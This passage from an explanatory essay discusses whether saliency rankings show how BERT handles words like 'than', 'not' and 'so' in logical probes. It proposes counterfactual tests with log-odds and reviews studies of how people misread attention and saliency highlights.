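| so | 480 | 240 | 50% |
| not | 240 | 144 | 60% |
| lawyer | 24 | 21 | 88% |

The top three words by votes won are "than", "so" and "not". Ranking by success rate instead puts "lawyer" first and "so" last. Even a success rate of 50% would be well above the chance rate of about 21% for 15 candidate words, so the base rates could turn out to support Zhou and colleagues.

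A high rate still wouldn't show that BERT connects these words with the logic of the probes. They could rank high in any sentence where a model has to predict a word. Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*, found that five small language models relied mainly on syntactic cues when predicting the next word of a story. Unlike BERT, those models read only from left to right, so the evidence is indirect. A direct test would check whether "so" and "than" rank high as often in ordinary sentences where nothing has to be inferred.

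Hiding one word at a time would show what BERT uses each word for. Suppose that hiding "than" in the lawyer sentence lowers the probability of "more" from 0.60 to 0.10 and that of "less" from 0.30 to 0.05. Both lose five sixths of their probability, so BERT needs "than" to predict a comparative. With "than" hidden, "more" is still twice as likely as "less". A ranking with "than" at the top would therefore be faithful to the prediction, but it wouldn't explain why BERT gives "more" a higher probability than "less".

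"Not" is the most useful of the three to test, because it should reverse the answer. Taking it out altogether would shorten the sentence, so it is better to swap it for another adverb, such as "clearly". The researcher should also reverse the roles of the two people. The right answers are then:

| | "so Alice is clearly ..." | "so Alice is not ..." |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is Bob's lawyer | less | more |
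| Bob is Alice's lawyer | more | less |

For each of the four sentences, let

$$c = \ln \frac{p(\text{more})}{p(\text{less})}$$

If BERT uses "not" as a negation, changing "clearly" to "not" should raise $c$ when Alice is the lawyer and lower it when Bob is. If BERT has only learned that "not more" is a more common phrase than "not less", the change should raise $c$ in both cases. If $c$ hardly changes, "not" has little effect on the prediction, whatever its saliency score.

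Accuracy alone could miss a real effect, because a model can make some use of a negation and still get half the answers wrong if it prefers "more". Suppose that with Alice as the lawyer, "more" and "less" have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 after "clearly", and 0.40 and 0.05 after "not". BERT picks "more" both times and is right once, which is no better than guessing, but $c$ still rises from 1.10 to 2.08, as it should. Zhou and colleagues may therefore have both overrated and underrated BERT on this point.

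In one example of this direct kind of evidence, Kim and colleagues changed "clearly, great fun" to "clearly not great fun", and a classifier's probability of a positive review fell from 0.979 to 0.457. The classifier reacted strongly to "not", but not strongly enough to give a confident negative answer. The example doesn't show how BERT handles negation in the probes, because it comes from a sentiment classifier.

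Zhou and colleagues claim that BERT recognises the relevant words but fails to draw the right inference, not that it understands "than", "not" and "so". The low accuracy supports their claim about inference without any saliency scores, but their claim about recognition needs the tests above.

### How people read the highlights

Even a faithful ranking can mislead the person reading it. In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) studied only tasks in which attention weights agree well with other importance measures. They tested whether attention maps increase people's trust in a model and reliance on it, and concluded that the maps don't work as explanations even for these tasks.

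In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) studied how people read individual scores. They showed 100 people sentences from Wikipedia with each word coloured by its importance to a fact-checking model. Participants rated how important one word in each of 150 sentences had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. Ideally the rating would depend only on that word's colour. For 64 participants the colours were random instead, so any pattern in their ratings that the colours didn't explain had to come from the reader or the text.

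The ratings also varied with a word's length, capital letters and grammatical role, which agrees with an earlier study of restaurant reviews. In the experiment with random colours, a strong colour on the word to the left made the rated word seem more important if the two belonged to the same phrase, as "New" and "York" do, and less important by contrast if they were unrelated. The other 36 participants saw real importance scores. Their ratings also showed both kinds of effect, but from the word to the right within a phrase.

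In the lawyer sentence, a reader might therefore overrate "law" because "the" has a strong colour, or underrate "than" because "Bob" has one. No amount of averaging would remove these errors, because the reader makes them after the tool has finished. Jacovi and colleagues tested only coloured English text. In a plain list of top words, like the one Zhou and colleagues compiled, no word has a coloured neighbour, but readers may still give a long word such as "ignorant" more weight than a short one such as "so".
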